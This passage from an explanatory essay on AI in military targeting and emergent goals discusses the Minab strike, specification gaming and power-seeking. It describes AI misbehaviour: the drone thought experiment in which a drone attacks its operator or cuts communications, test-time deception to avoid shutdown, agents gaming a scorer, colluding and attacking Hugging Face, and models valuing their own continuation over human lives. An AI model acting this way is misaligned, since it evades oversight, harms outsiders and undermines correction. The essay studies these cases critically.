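Two other checks might have added new information. US doctrine includes an optional step, target vetting, in which staff test the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a war would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether anyone at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, requested it. Central Command also had a team for reducing civilian harm, whose work included mapping where civilians were. Bloomberg's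 sources said that the Pentagon had cut this team from ten people to one and that nobody on it reviewed the school. If the team had three 12-hour days to review 1,000 targets, the cut would have reduced the staff time available for each target from about 22 minutes to about two.

In July, PressTV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) relayed a CNN report that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was out of date. PressTV is an Iranian state outlet, but O'Connor also lists ignored warnings among the causes that US officials have given to the media. If the claim is true, some approvers had reason to doubt the intelligence and went ahead anyway, which makes it much harder to say that a bad record misled them.

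### Who should have caught the old record

Some of the officials who spoke to Bloomberg blame reliance on AI. They say Central Command staff expected Maven to detect outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not. This is automation bias by omission. The students in Skitka's experiment made the same kind of error when they stopped watching their gauges, though their aid was at least supposed to alert them to problems.

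Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the quality of the data in Maven or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software caused the mistake. The two accounts can both be true, because Maven may have worked as Palantir designed it while its users counted on a check that it did not contain. People familiar with the contracts told Bloomberg that the government is responsible for data quality, so the company may well be right about its formal duties.

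Palantir's moral position is weaker. After the strike, it built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with them told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. Such a check was therefore possible, though we do not know whether it would have caught the Minab entry or how long it took to build. A maker that sells a tool to speed up target selection can also foresee that users will have less time to check the data themselves. How much Palantir is to blame depends partly on what it knew about its users' expectations before the war, and there is no public record of that.

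Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for civilian-harm features in AI tools, "so they don't get them". Makers can add these features without being asked, though the customer shares the fault for not requesting them. It would be a modest change to show the dates of the newest image and the newest human review beside each target on the screen. Some targeting experts suggest automatically checking targets against public services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person.

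Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, blames the Pentagon for discarding its own safeguards and thinks that blaming AI misses the point. From 2022 the Pentagon had a plan to reduce civilian harm, partly by using AI, and it hired about 166 people to carry it out. Under Hegseth, it scrapped the policies and eliminated the posts. Crootof notes that US forces also killed civilians by mistake in Afghanistan in 2015 and 2021, and that a study of more than 2,000 incidents attributed half of the civilian harm there to misidentification.

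The history of the database entry supports Crootof. Staff were in no rush when they reviewed the building several times between 2019 and the war, yet they left the entry unchanged, so a slower campaign might have struck the same school. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, from which the system grew, takes a similar view. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined so much as a career that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

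But her reading understates what the software changed. Faster tools let planners use an old database for more than 1,000 targets within days. If 1 percent of the entries were badly out of date, a staff that prepared ten targets a day would come across an outdated entry about every ten days and have time to investigate it, while a staff that prepared 1,000 a day would come across ten daily. The institution decided to work that fast, and Maven made that pace possible.

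Stale entries were a foreseeable error. During the war in Syria in the mid-2010s, some US target data was 10 or 20 years old, and in 2020 the Government Accountability Office reported long-standing deficiencies in the database system. Someone could also have estimated the error rate. If 1 percent of the entries were seriously wrong, checking 300 at random would have had a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. At Minab, unlike in the Kenwood and Iran Air 655 cases, a person had already noticed the specific error. The analyst's note was seven years old when the missiles hit, and anyone who searched online could have found the school.

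### Tracking and tracing

People debating such weapons usually demand "meaningful human control", a phrase that is easy to endorse because it leaves open what control requires. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They start from a theory of free will on which a person controls her action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that she has made her own. They extend this theory to systems of people and machines, and set two conditions for control, tracking and tracing.

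A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. One test is whether changing a morally important fact changes the outcome. At Minab, a military building became a school, and the site remained a target. The commanders presumably accepted that they must not bomb schools, but the process responded to the database entry rather than the building. The process therefore failed the test, even though people took part at every stage.

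The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and to recognise that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. The people who approved the target knew that they would answer for it, but some of them apparently misunderstood Maven. Palantir's engineers presumably knew that Maven did not check the intelligence, but they did not approve targets. A commander who understood that limit and still chose the pace would meet the condition. The Pentagon's inquiry could show whether there was such a commander.

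A difficulty with the account is deciding whose reasons a system has to track. The targeting process tracked the administration's wish for an overwhelming opening assault very well, but it failed to track the reason to spare civilians. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can answer that only the morally relevant reasons count, but then people who disagree about how much risk to civilians a fast attack justifies will also disagree about whether the system was under control. This hardly matters at Minab, since nobody has argued that destroying the school served any military purpose.

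Their conditions also explain why human approval at the last step is neither enough nor always necessary. An officer who clicks "approve" every 43 seconds satisfies a rule that a human must decide, but the process still does not respond to the facts. A well-tested missile interceptor in an area where nothing else flies might meet both conditions without anyone approving each shot.

### The person nearest the machine

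Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that it is often unjust, though natural, to blame an approver who fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish writes that the human operator of a highly automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it, even though the operator had little control over what happened.

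One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its speed sensors iced over, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, put the aircraft into a stall. Much of the commentary blamed the pilots. They did make serious mistakes, but other people had designed the automation that left them out of practice and then handed them control when the sensors failed.

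The easiest people to blame for Minab would be the reviewers who trusted Maven, the one remaining member of the civilian-harm team, or the analyst who put a correct observation into the wrong software. None of them left the databases unconnected, cut the team or ordered the pace. The complaint that "some personnel" relied too heavily on AI already begins to shift blame onto people like them. It may be accurate, but others had already given those personnel more than 1,000 targets and only a few days.

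By Elish's argument, the less a person could change, the less blame they deserve for approving the target. A senior commander had more of an ability to change things, and could have ordered the optional vetting or taken unverified sites off the first day's list. If commanders did bypass warnings, the argument does not excuse them at all. Crootof expects that it will also be tempting to blame the technology for the strike. An official who does so draws attention away from the people who chose how to use it.

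If a maker knows when she designs the approval screen that an operator will have less than a minute to decide and will see only the data the software has already used, she has reason to expect that the operator will approve nearly everything. She can still sell the product as having a human in the loop, but she cannot fairly count on that person to catch its mistakes.

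## How a trained system can acquire a goal nobody specified

Training can produce an emergent goal, an aim that a system's behaviour consistently serves although no maker specified it. None of the systems described so far did harm by pursuing such a goal. Patriot's computer applied rules that engineers had written, and Maven ranked a school using an old database entry.

The word "goal" describes behaviour here. A chess program has the goal of winning in the sense that its moves keep leading towards checkmate, whatever its opponent does. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses the word in roughly this way, and its definition doesn't require the system to want anything or to represent its goal internally.

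An emergent goal can arise in three ways. The maker may write a flawed objective, which the system satisfies exactly as written. The objective may be correct, but the system learns a different aim that scored just as well in training. Or the system may pursue something, such as staying switched on, because doing so helps achieve almost any aim.

Most of the experiments use reinforcement learning. A system called an agent tries out actions and receives points, known as reward, for some of the results. A training algorithm then makes the agent more likely to repeat the actions that led to more points. The maker decides what earns points but doesn't write the rule the finished agent uses to choose its actions.

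### The drone that attacked its operator

Researchers call it specification gaming when a system scores well on a flawed objective in a way its makers did not want. The best-known military example is a simulation that never took place. In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described it to a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in Britain. In his story, a simulated drone had to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, but a human operator had the final say on each strike. According to the society's summary, which Willison (2023) reproduced, training had reinforced destroying the sites, so the drone treated the operator's refusals as interference and attacked the operator. In the rest of the story, quoted in Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator*, the trainers took points away for killing the operator, and the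 drone destroyed the communication tower instead.

On 2 June 2023 the society added a correction, quoted in Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, in which Hamilton said he had misspoken and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. The copy in Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* adds that the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, real or simulated, though Hamilton still considered the outcome plausible.

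The story is therefore not evidence of how drones behave, but the incentive it describes is easy to calculate. Suppose the drone earns 10 points for each site it destroys and nothing when the operator aborts, which happens in four cases out of ten. Its expected score is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 points per site. If abort orders never reached it, its expected score would be 10, so losing contact with the operator would add 4 points per site.

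A penalty for killing the operator does not remove the incentive to lose contact. A 50-point penalty would outweigh the gain on a mission with 10 sites, where losing contact is worth 40 points, but not on one with 20 sites, where it is worth 80. Even an enormous penalty would not reduce the gain from destroying the tower. The maker would have to think of and penalize every way to lose contact, including flying behind a hill.

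It works better to award 10 points for obeying an abort as well. The drone then earns 10 points per site with or without an operator, so it gains nothing by cutting the link. But occasional misses upset this balance. If one strike in ten misses, an approved strike earns only 9 points on average while an obeyed abort earns 10, so the drone would score higher by proposing targets that the operator is likely to refuse.

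Another option is to deduct 10 points whenever the drone destroys a site the operator would have refused, whether or not the abort gets through. The maker can do this in a simulation because she decides in advance which sites are off limits. A drone that has lost contact and strikes every site now averages 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points per site, so the operator's messages help it score higher.

| How the maker scores refusals | Points per site in contact | Points per site without contact | Gain from losing contact |
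|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for obeying an abort | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 for obeying an abort | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| −10 for destroying a site the operator would refuse | 6 | 2 | −4 |

The last scheme covers only the refusals the maker thought to simulate, and one reason to have an operator is to catch cases the maker did not think of.

An incentive also doesn't guarantee the behaviour. To learn to attack the tower, a drone would have to hit it by chance during training and score more afterwards, or be able to predict that hitting it would raise its score. The drone could not learn this from experience in a simulator that has no tower, or in one where destroying the tower leaves the radio working.

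### A coin at the end of every level

A correct scoring rule doesn't guarantee the right goal either. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles and enemies, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and none for anything else. The levels varied, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably.

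For the test, the researchers moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. During training, getting the coin and going right had earned the same points in every level, so the reward did not distinguish the intended goal from the other. The agent learned to go right, apparently because that was easier to learn.

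Two further tests support this interpretation. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall at the end, it kept moving right in all 114 trials. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent scored almost the same whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests it hit coins only by accident.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system competently pursues, in new conditions, an aim that matched the intended one only in training. A system that had lost its skills would instead fail, for example by getting stuck or dying. To tell the two apart, Langosco and colleagues compare how well two explanations predict an agent's behaviour: that it is pursuing some reward, or that it is following a fixed routine. In a small grid world, their formula gave a 99.99 percent probability that a policy heading for its target's former location was pursuing a reward. The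 probability was about 7 percent for a policy that had memorised a route and got lost. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical for large systems.

Shah and colleagues give several more examples. One agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent kept following it and losing points, even though it could observe its own score. In another test, they showed Gopher, a large language model, ten worked examples that each required asking for two unknown values before doing a sum. When they gave it 6 + 2, it asked, "What's 6?"

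A third example is closer to security work. An agent earned points for collecting apples, lost points when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. It trained in 25-step episodes, with monsters almost always present. In 200-step tests, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. By destroying the monsters, the agent had created conditions unfamiliar to it. A security system that drives away the threats it trained on could do the same.

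Makers can therefore foresee this kind of error, but they cannot learn its rate from these studies. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to produce the effect, so the examples are weak evidence of how often it occurs in practice.

The idea of an unspecified goal has also been applied to image classifiers, including a controversial 2016 attempt to predict criminality from photographs of faces. Critics suggested that the people labelled non-criminal were smiling and the others were frowning, so the software may have learned to detect smiles. When a system only outputs a label, calling what it learned a goal adds little to calling it a proxy. The term "goal" is more useful for a system that can change its actions to reach the same end.

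### A hypothetical patrol drone

In a hypothetical case, a company trains an unarmed patrol drone in simulation to guard a depot. The drone earns 10 points for finding an armed intruder, keeping him in view and calling the guards, and it loses 10 points for calling them about anyone else. These scores reflect what the company wants, but in all 1,000 training scenarios the armed intruder walks towards the fence, while unarmed people walk along it or away from it. "Follow armed people" and "follow people who approach the fence" therefore earn the same points. If movement is easier to detect from the air than a weapon, the drone may learn the second goal.

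One night a maintenance worker walks up to the fence to repair a light. The drone finds him, follows him around the buildings and keeps calling the guards. Meanwhile it ignores an armed thief walking away from the depot. The drone's skill makes the mistake worse, because a clumsier drone would have lost sight of the worker. It would have got a perfect score on another 200 test scenarios from the same simulator.

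Here the company labelled every threat correctly, but the drone learned a proxy during training. In Chicago, the developers themselves chose arrests as the proxy.

If the armed person had walked away from the fence in 20 of the 1,000 scenarios, the wrong aim would have failed in all 20, and those failures would have pushed training somewhat towards the right one. Small changes like this can help a lot. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2 percent of the training levels, their agent became much more likely to go for it. But the company has to realise that it needs to vary the direction of movement. Shah and colleagues point out that many conditions always stay fixed during training, such as the absence of a major world war. That assumption could matter a great deal to the maker of a military system.

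Shah and colleagues also discuss training several models and asking a person to decide when the models disagree. If one model had learned to respond to weapons and another to anyone approaching the fence, they would disagree about the maintenance worker, and a guard could look at the picture. This fails if every model has learned the same easy proxy. Shah and colleagues also warn that requiring unanimous agreement may make a system too cautious to be useful.

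### Sub-goals that help with almost anything

In Hamilton's story, the drone destroyed the tower only because this would help it to destroy missile sites. Destroying the tower was an instrumental goal, meaning one that a system pursues as a means to another. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that highly intelligent agents would tend to seek power in pursuit of their goals. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument more general, saying that some sub-goals help with so many different final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Most tasks, for example, are easier with more money, computing power or access. An agent also cannot finish its task once it is switched off, so on this argument it could resist being switched off without fearing death.

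Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this argument into a theorem. They consider a world with a finite number of states and fixed probabilities of moving between them after each action. A reward function gives each state a number of points. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that earns the highest possible expected total, usually with later points counting for less. They measure the power an agent has in a state s by how well it could do from there, averaged over many reward functions R:

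power(s) = [(1 − γ) / γ] × average over R of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the highest total of points the agent can expect when it starts in s, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later points get in that total. The formula subtracts R(s), the points for the starting state, because the agent is already there and cannot change them. The factor at the front puts the total back on the scale of a single state's points.

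Suppose the points for each state are a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is off and must stay off gets 0.5 on average. An agent that can stay in either of two states can pick the better one, which is worth 2/3 on average. With three states, the average is 3/4.

The theorem relies on symmetry. In a simple case, one action shuts the agent down, and another lets it settle permanently in state A, B or C. If a reward function gives shutdown the most points, swapping those points with the points for A, B or C gives another reward function, for which staying on is better. So if the points are random and only the agent's final state matters, shutdown is best in one case out of four and staying on is best in the other three. With 99 states to settle in, staying on would be best in 99 cases out of 100. Turner and colleagues prove more general results for environments where the futures open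 to the agent after one action include a copy of those open to it after another. They show that many environments in which an agent can be shut down have this property.

The result assumes a finite world and an agent that chooses optimally, and "most reward functions" means most of the ways of distributing points among the states. Makers do not choose objectives at random, and if a maker gives enough points for shutdown, shutting down is optimal. Turner and colleagues make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible, and they leave extending the result to learned policies for future work.

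One objection is that trained systems need not resemble optimal agents. The CoinRun agent did not, since an optimal player would have gone to the coin. Training strengthens whatever behavior earned points in the situations that arose. If nobody tried to switch an agent off during training, resisting would have earned it nothing, so it may never have learned to resist. Turner and colleagues describe the view that fears of power-seeking AI come from treating machines like people, citing critics including the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Their theorem shows that power-seeking can follow from the structure of a problem without any human-like instinct, but it does not show that a particular trained system will seek power.

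An agent can acquire an instrumental goal even if it is far from optimal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze where it earned points only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. It had learned to collect keys as a means of opening chests and continued when this no longer helped. Collecting spare keys in a game is still very different from seeking power over people.

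Shah and colleagues describe a more worrying hypothetical case, in which a system has the wrong aim and knows that its makers will shut it down if it behaves badly. Behaving well during testing would then serve its aim, and its test results would be identical to those of a system with the right aim.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Language-model agents are a better test of these arguments than game-playing agents, because they can plan. They carry out long tasks on a computer and write out their reasoning as they go. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the research organisation METR has recorded 44 cases in which leading developers' agents went against what their users wanted, escaped from a test environment or fabricated results.

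One of the most closely studied incidents took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had begun exchanging messages. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many of the agents had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible. Their goal was to find out how the test was scored so that they could get a passing score anyway.

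METR used another AI system to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest period. It classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 66 as seeking shared infrastructure or login credentials, and 21 as trying to help other agents. An agent could fall into more than one category, and METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

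The attempts to get a passing score without completing the task resemble specification gaming. The focus on credentials and infrastructure fits the argument about instrumental goals, since both are useful for almost any task on a computer. METR also found that agents often attacked without a clear plan for how it would help, on the chance of finding something useful.

It is harder to explain why the agents helped one another. Nobody had instructed them to, and some risked failing their own tasks to obtain information for the group. Their helping is the incident's best candidate for a goal that nobody specified, but several of these agents had already concluded that they would probably fail, so they had little to lose. A commenter on an investigator's post on the blog Planned Obsolescence suggests a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and communicating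 and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do so. This explains most of what happened, but not why agents gave help that did nothing for their own tasks.

The agents' mistake also differed from the one in CoinRun, where nothing in training showed the agent which aim the researchers intended. Many of OpenAI's agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these concerns rarely stopped them. A maker therefore cannot assume that a system will follow a rule just because it can state the rule correctly.

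The evidence that the agents set out to deceive people is weak. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, although they tried hard to fool an automated scorer. METR's search found a few agents that considered alerting a person to what was happening, but none that tried.

METR's investigation could not establish where these aims came from. It did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. If the agents that did so earned more reward, training may have strengthened the habit, but METR did not examine this. METR also relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning, which may not fully reveal what drove their behaviour, and on AI systems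 to analyse that reasoning. The incident took place in a hacking test with impossible tasks, so it is weak evidence of how often agents would act like this in ordinary use.

### Whether an emergent goal has caused an accident

Investigators have not traced any widely known military accident to an emergent goal. The Patriot, Vincennes and Minab cases had other causes, and Hamilton's drone did not exist.

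In computer security, whether trained systems have acquired goals nobody specified depends on whether sub-goals count. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they caused a real security breach at an outside company. OpenAI had given them a test to pass but had not asked them to break into another company or help one another. It is reasonable to say that emergent sub-goals caused this incident, at least in part. It is less clear that the agents had a final aim nobody had given them.

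The lack of military cases is some evidence that a maker with limited time should first deal with bad rules, bad records and hurried people, which are enough to explain the deaths described so far. But the lack of cases is weak evidence about future weapons that learn from reward, because the systems in these accidents did not learn that way. Even if such a weapon completed 30 independent missions without an accident of this kind, the true accident rate could still plausibly be as high as about 10 percent. A good record in familiar conditions would be even less reassuring if conditions then changed, since the CoinRun agent also had a good record until the researchers moved the coin.

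Investigators could also miss an emergent goal. If guards stopped the maintenance worker in the patrol-drone example, they would probably record a false positive. The report would look the same whether the drone had mistaken his drill for a gun or had learned to follow anyone who approached the fence. To find out which, someone would have to run the drone again with the worker walking in different directions, with and without the drill. METR wants outside experts to be allowed, among other things, to run the models and analyse their training data after serious incidents.

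## Whether language models rank human lives, and whether the ranking matters

Makers of software that reads reports and ranks people or places by danger can now build it on a general-purpose language model instead of training their own. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists several American military projects of this kind. One is Defense Llama, which Scale AI made by further training Meta's Llama 3 for military planning. Maven, which US planners used in Iran, also included a language model.

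Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text, then train it further to make its answers more helpful and less harmful. No one writes down at either stage how much a life in each country should count. But the people who wrote the text paid more attention to some places than to others, and the model could pick up a weighting from the text. A company that builds on the model also gets any such weighting, and may never think to look for it because its product only summarises reports or scores suspects.

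### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such weightings in 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, showed each model two at a time, and asked which it would prefer. The model could answer only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions with the options swapped, because a model that always picks A would otherwise seem to have preferences.

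They then turned the choices into numbers. Each outcome x gets a utility, which they treat as a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x) because a model does not always give the same answer. The chance that the model picks x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The chance is 50 percent if the two means are equal, and 84 percent if they differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5. A computer searches for the means and variances that best fit all the answers.

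To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people N in each country X and fitted a curve:

U_X(N) = a_X × ln(N) + b_X

Because utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives, going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much utility as going from 1 to 10. An exchange rate is the number of lives in one country that has the same utility as a given number in another. In an invented example, a is 1 for both the United States and Japan, while b is 0 for the United States and 2.3 for Japan. One Japanese life then has a utility of 1 × ln(1) + 2.3, or 2.3. For N American lives to match it, ln(N) must be 2.3, so the exchange rate is about 10 American lives to one Japanese life.

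Mazeika and colleagues reported roughly that rate for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. They note that a model may deny such preferences when asked about them directly.

Mazeika and colleagues mainly found that larger models had more coherent preferences. A model's preferences are incoherent if it picks x over y and y over z, but then z over x. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of the sampled triples formed such a cycle. Larger models also had more similar preferences to one another, which they attribute to overlapping training text. If they are right, a maker who dislikes how one model weighs lives may find that a competitor's model weighs them in much the same way.

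However, a model can have a high exchange rate with only a slight national preference. When a is the same for both countries, the rate depends only on the gap between the two values of b, divided by a, so dividing both a and the gap by ten leaves the rate in the example at 10 to 1. With variances of 0.5, the original model picks one Japanese life over one American life 99 percent of the time, while the model with the smaller values does so only 59 percent of the time. That model's exchange rate is still high because it barely distinguishes one life from ten, which is arguably a worse fault than national preference in software that weighs casualties.

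### The same choice inside a different task

The rankings persisted across translations and changes of wording. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task instead. They had five models choose between outcomes while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The 50 outcomes included preventing one death in each of seven world regions, gaining or owing money, and events such as nuclear war.

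For each pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues divided one utility by the other in each of the five contexts, then divided the largest ratio by the smallest. The median result, averaged over the models, was 2.47 for outcomes of every kind and 1.89 for human lives measured against large sums of money. A result of 2.47 means that an outcome worth twice as much as another in one context could be worth almost five times as much in a different one. These results are ratios between utilities, whereas Mazeika and colleagues counted how many lives were equally valuable, so the two sets of figures cannot be combined.

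Some of the shifts would matter a great deal to a safety tester. In the school-essay context, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing modification of the AI above preventing one death in six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in the video-script context and for none in the other three contexts, so a tester who asked the plain question, with no task around it, would have missed this ranking.

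The broad order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between any two rankings. Outcomes shifted within categories, and shifted more among human lives, animals and self-preservation than among world events. In a related test in which one model compared countries, changing the task made a significant difference in 37 percent of cases, while rewording the question did so in 10 percent.

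Trhlik and colleagues did not establish whether the task changes a model's preferences or only its guess about what the user wants to read. That distinction matters for understanding the model, but a maker whose product acts on the answer has the same problem either way.

### Preferences that did not improve the work

A model could have a stable ranking that makes no difference to how it behaves. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first replicated the rankings in seven models. Utilities fitted to some of a model's choices predicted its other choices with 94 percent accuracy on average. Zhou and Ackerman then tried to use the preferred outcomes as incentives. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition, and the prompt promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. The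 model had ranked that outcome high in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Three other models judged the entries without seeing the promise.

Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the comparisons (95 percent confidence interval, 48.7 to 53.6 percent). Even the prospect of saving 1,000 people did not produce better work than no stakes. The models could do better work, since entries written after an explicit appeal for effort won 76.8 percent of the time. When the prize would fund something harmful, entries won only 40.5 percent. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to reject, so this result may reflect deliberate training more than a hidden preference.

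Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences of this kind are not necessarily a safety concern. Their result weakens the fear that a model will work harder for a country it favours, though they did not test the latest frontier models. It is less reassuring about threat assessment, where the system's output is itself a choice. If an analyst uses a model to decide which of two reports is more urgent, a biased choice does harm even if the preference behind it doesn't affect the model's effort. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did predict their advice about donations and which requests they refused.

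A similar gap appears in games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from their answers to questions, then used those preferences to predict how the models would play the last round of several games, when there were no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would end up with. The size of their errors about the partner's payoff and the effect on the environment varied with the game and the model.

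Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found that a model's numbers can conflict even when the subject stays the same. They gave six models a description of a person's tastes and asked for the most that person would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. They also showed the models two offers and asked how much the price of the second would have to change to make the offers equally attractive. If the person would pay at most $400 for one flight and $300 for another, and both cost $250, the consistent answer is that the second must become $100 cheaper.

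Depending on the model, between 42 and 88 percent of these comparisons disagreed by more than random variation could explain. In 2 to 13 percent, the two methods clearly favoured opposite offers. No model's answers fitted a single set of dollar values across all the tests. The study does not refute the finding about lives, because it concerned other people's spending and because Mazeika and colleagues had used one type of question throughout. But it suggests that a maker who has a model score each suspect out of 100 cannot assume the model would put two suspects in the same order if it compared them directly.

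### The price of a missed threat

A threat-assessment system most needs an exchange rate between missed threats and false alarms. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated the equivalent rate for medical diagnosis in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, using DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and two reasoning settings of GPT-5. They asked each model how likely a patient was to have a condition and, separately, whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. They then calculated which penalties for a false positive, a false negative and a deferral would best explain the decisions. Like any threshold, the decisions imply how bad a missed case is relative to a false alarm.

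When Yamin and colleagues asked the models what costs they assigned to errors, the models often gave much higher ratios than their decisions implied. For GPT-5 in its minimal setting, the reported costs matched only 24 percent of its decisions. The costs estimated from its behaviour matched 82 percent, though the researchers had fitted those costs to the same decisions. By the cost rule for thresholds, a model that reports a ratio of 99 to 1 between missed threats and false alarms, but acts on 19 to 1, will flag people when the probability of a threat is above 5 percent instead of 1 percent. A maker who relied on the reported ratio would expect the model to catch threats that it will miss.

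Telling a model which costs to use usually moved its decisions in the right direction. But in 12.5 percent of the settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning, and 25 percent with minimal reasoning, the costs implied by its decisions moved the wrong way. Some models deferred almost every case, but deferred far fewer when Yamin and colleagues added a probability to the prompt. If a military tool behaved the same way, a developer who added a probability to its prompt, perhaps to be helpful, could greatly reduce the number of cases that reach a human approver.

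### Simulated strikes on civilians

Drinkall came closer to testing how models choose targets than a choice between two sentences can, by simulating an air war between six fictional nations. In each simulation, the same language model ran all six. On each of 14 turns, every nation could choose up to three actions from a list of 30, which included messages, cyber operations and 15 kinds of strike. Five were on military targets, five were on sites that serve both civilians and armed forces, such as bridges and power stations, and five were on purely civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models, with ten set in each of the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

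Two of the study's four metrics count strikes on civilian targets and on shared sites. The other two estimate the average and the worst civilian death toll from those strikes, using a fixed toll for each type of target based on three past attacks. A strike on a bridge counts as five deaths, and a strike on a hospital counts as 210.

| Model | Simulations with a civilian-target strike | Civilian-target strikes per simulation | Shared-site strikes per simulation |
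|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The choice of model affected civilian strikes much more than the region did. Expected deaths per strike on a civilian or shared site also rose, from an average of 16.5 in the early turns of the war to 27.7 in the late ones.

A simulation allowed up to 252 actions (6 × 14 × 3), and a sixth of the options were strikes on civilian targets, so choosing at random could have produced about 42 such strikes. Even Llama 3.1 therefore avoided civilian targets most of the time, but that is a low standard because the laws of war forbid all of these attacks.

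The strikes were also concentrated in a few runs. Gemini 2.5's roughly 27 strikes all occurred in five of its 30 runs. A maker who ran this simulation five times with Gemini 2.5 would have about a 40 percent chance of seeing no attack on a civilian target.

Drinkall acknowledges that filling half the list with strikes may have encouraged the models to attack, and that the study has no human baseline. Officers given the same list might have done better or worse. The three models were also standard commercial versions that are now old, and one adapted for military use could behave differently.

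*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) tested 21 commercial models with 519 prompts based on the law of war, rules of engagement and US military ethics rules. It measured how often the models answered correctly and how often they refused, and reported "critical gaps" in their safety for military use. This kind of test can show whether a model knows a rule, but not whether it would follow that rule on the twelfth turn of a war game.

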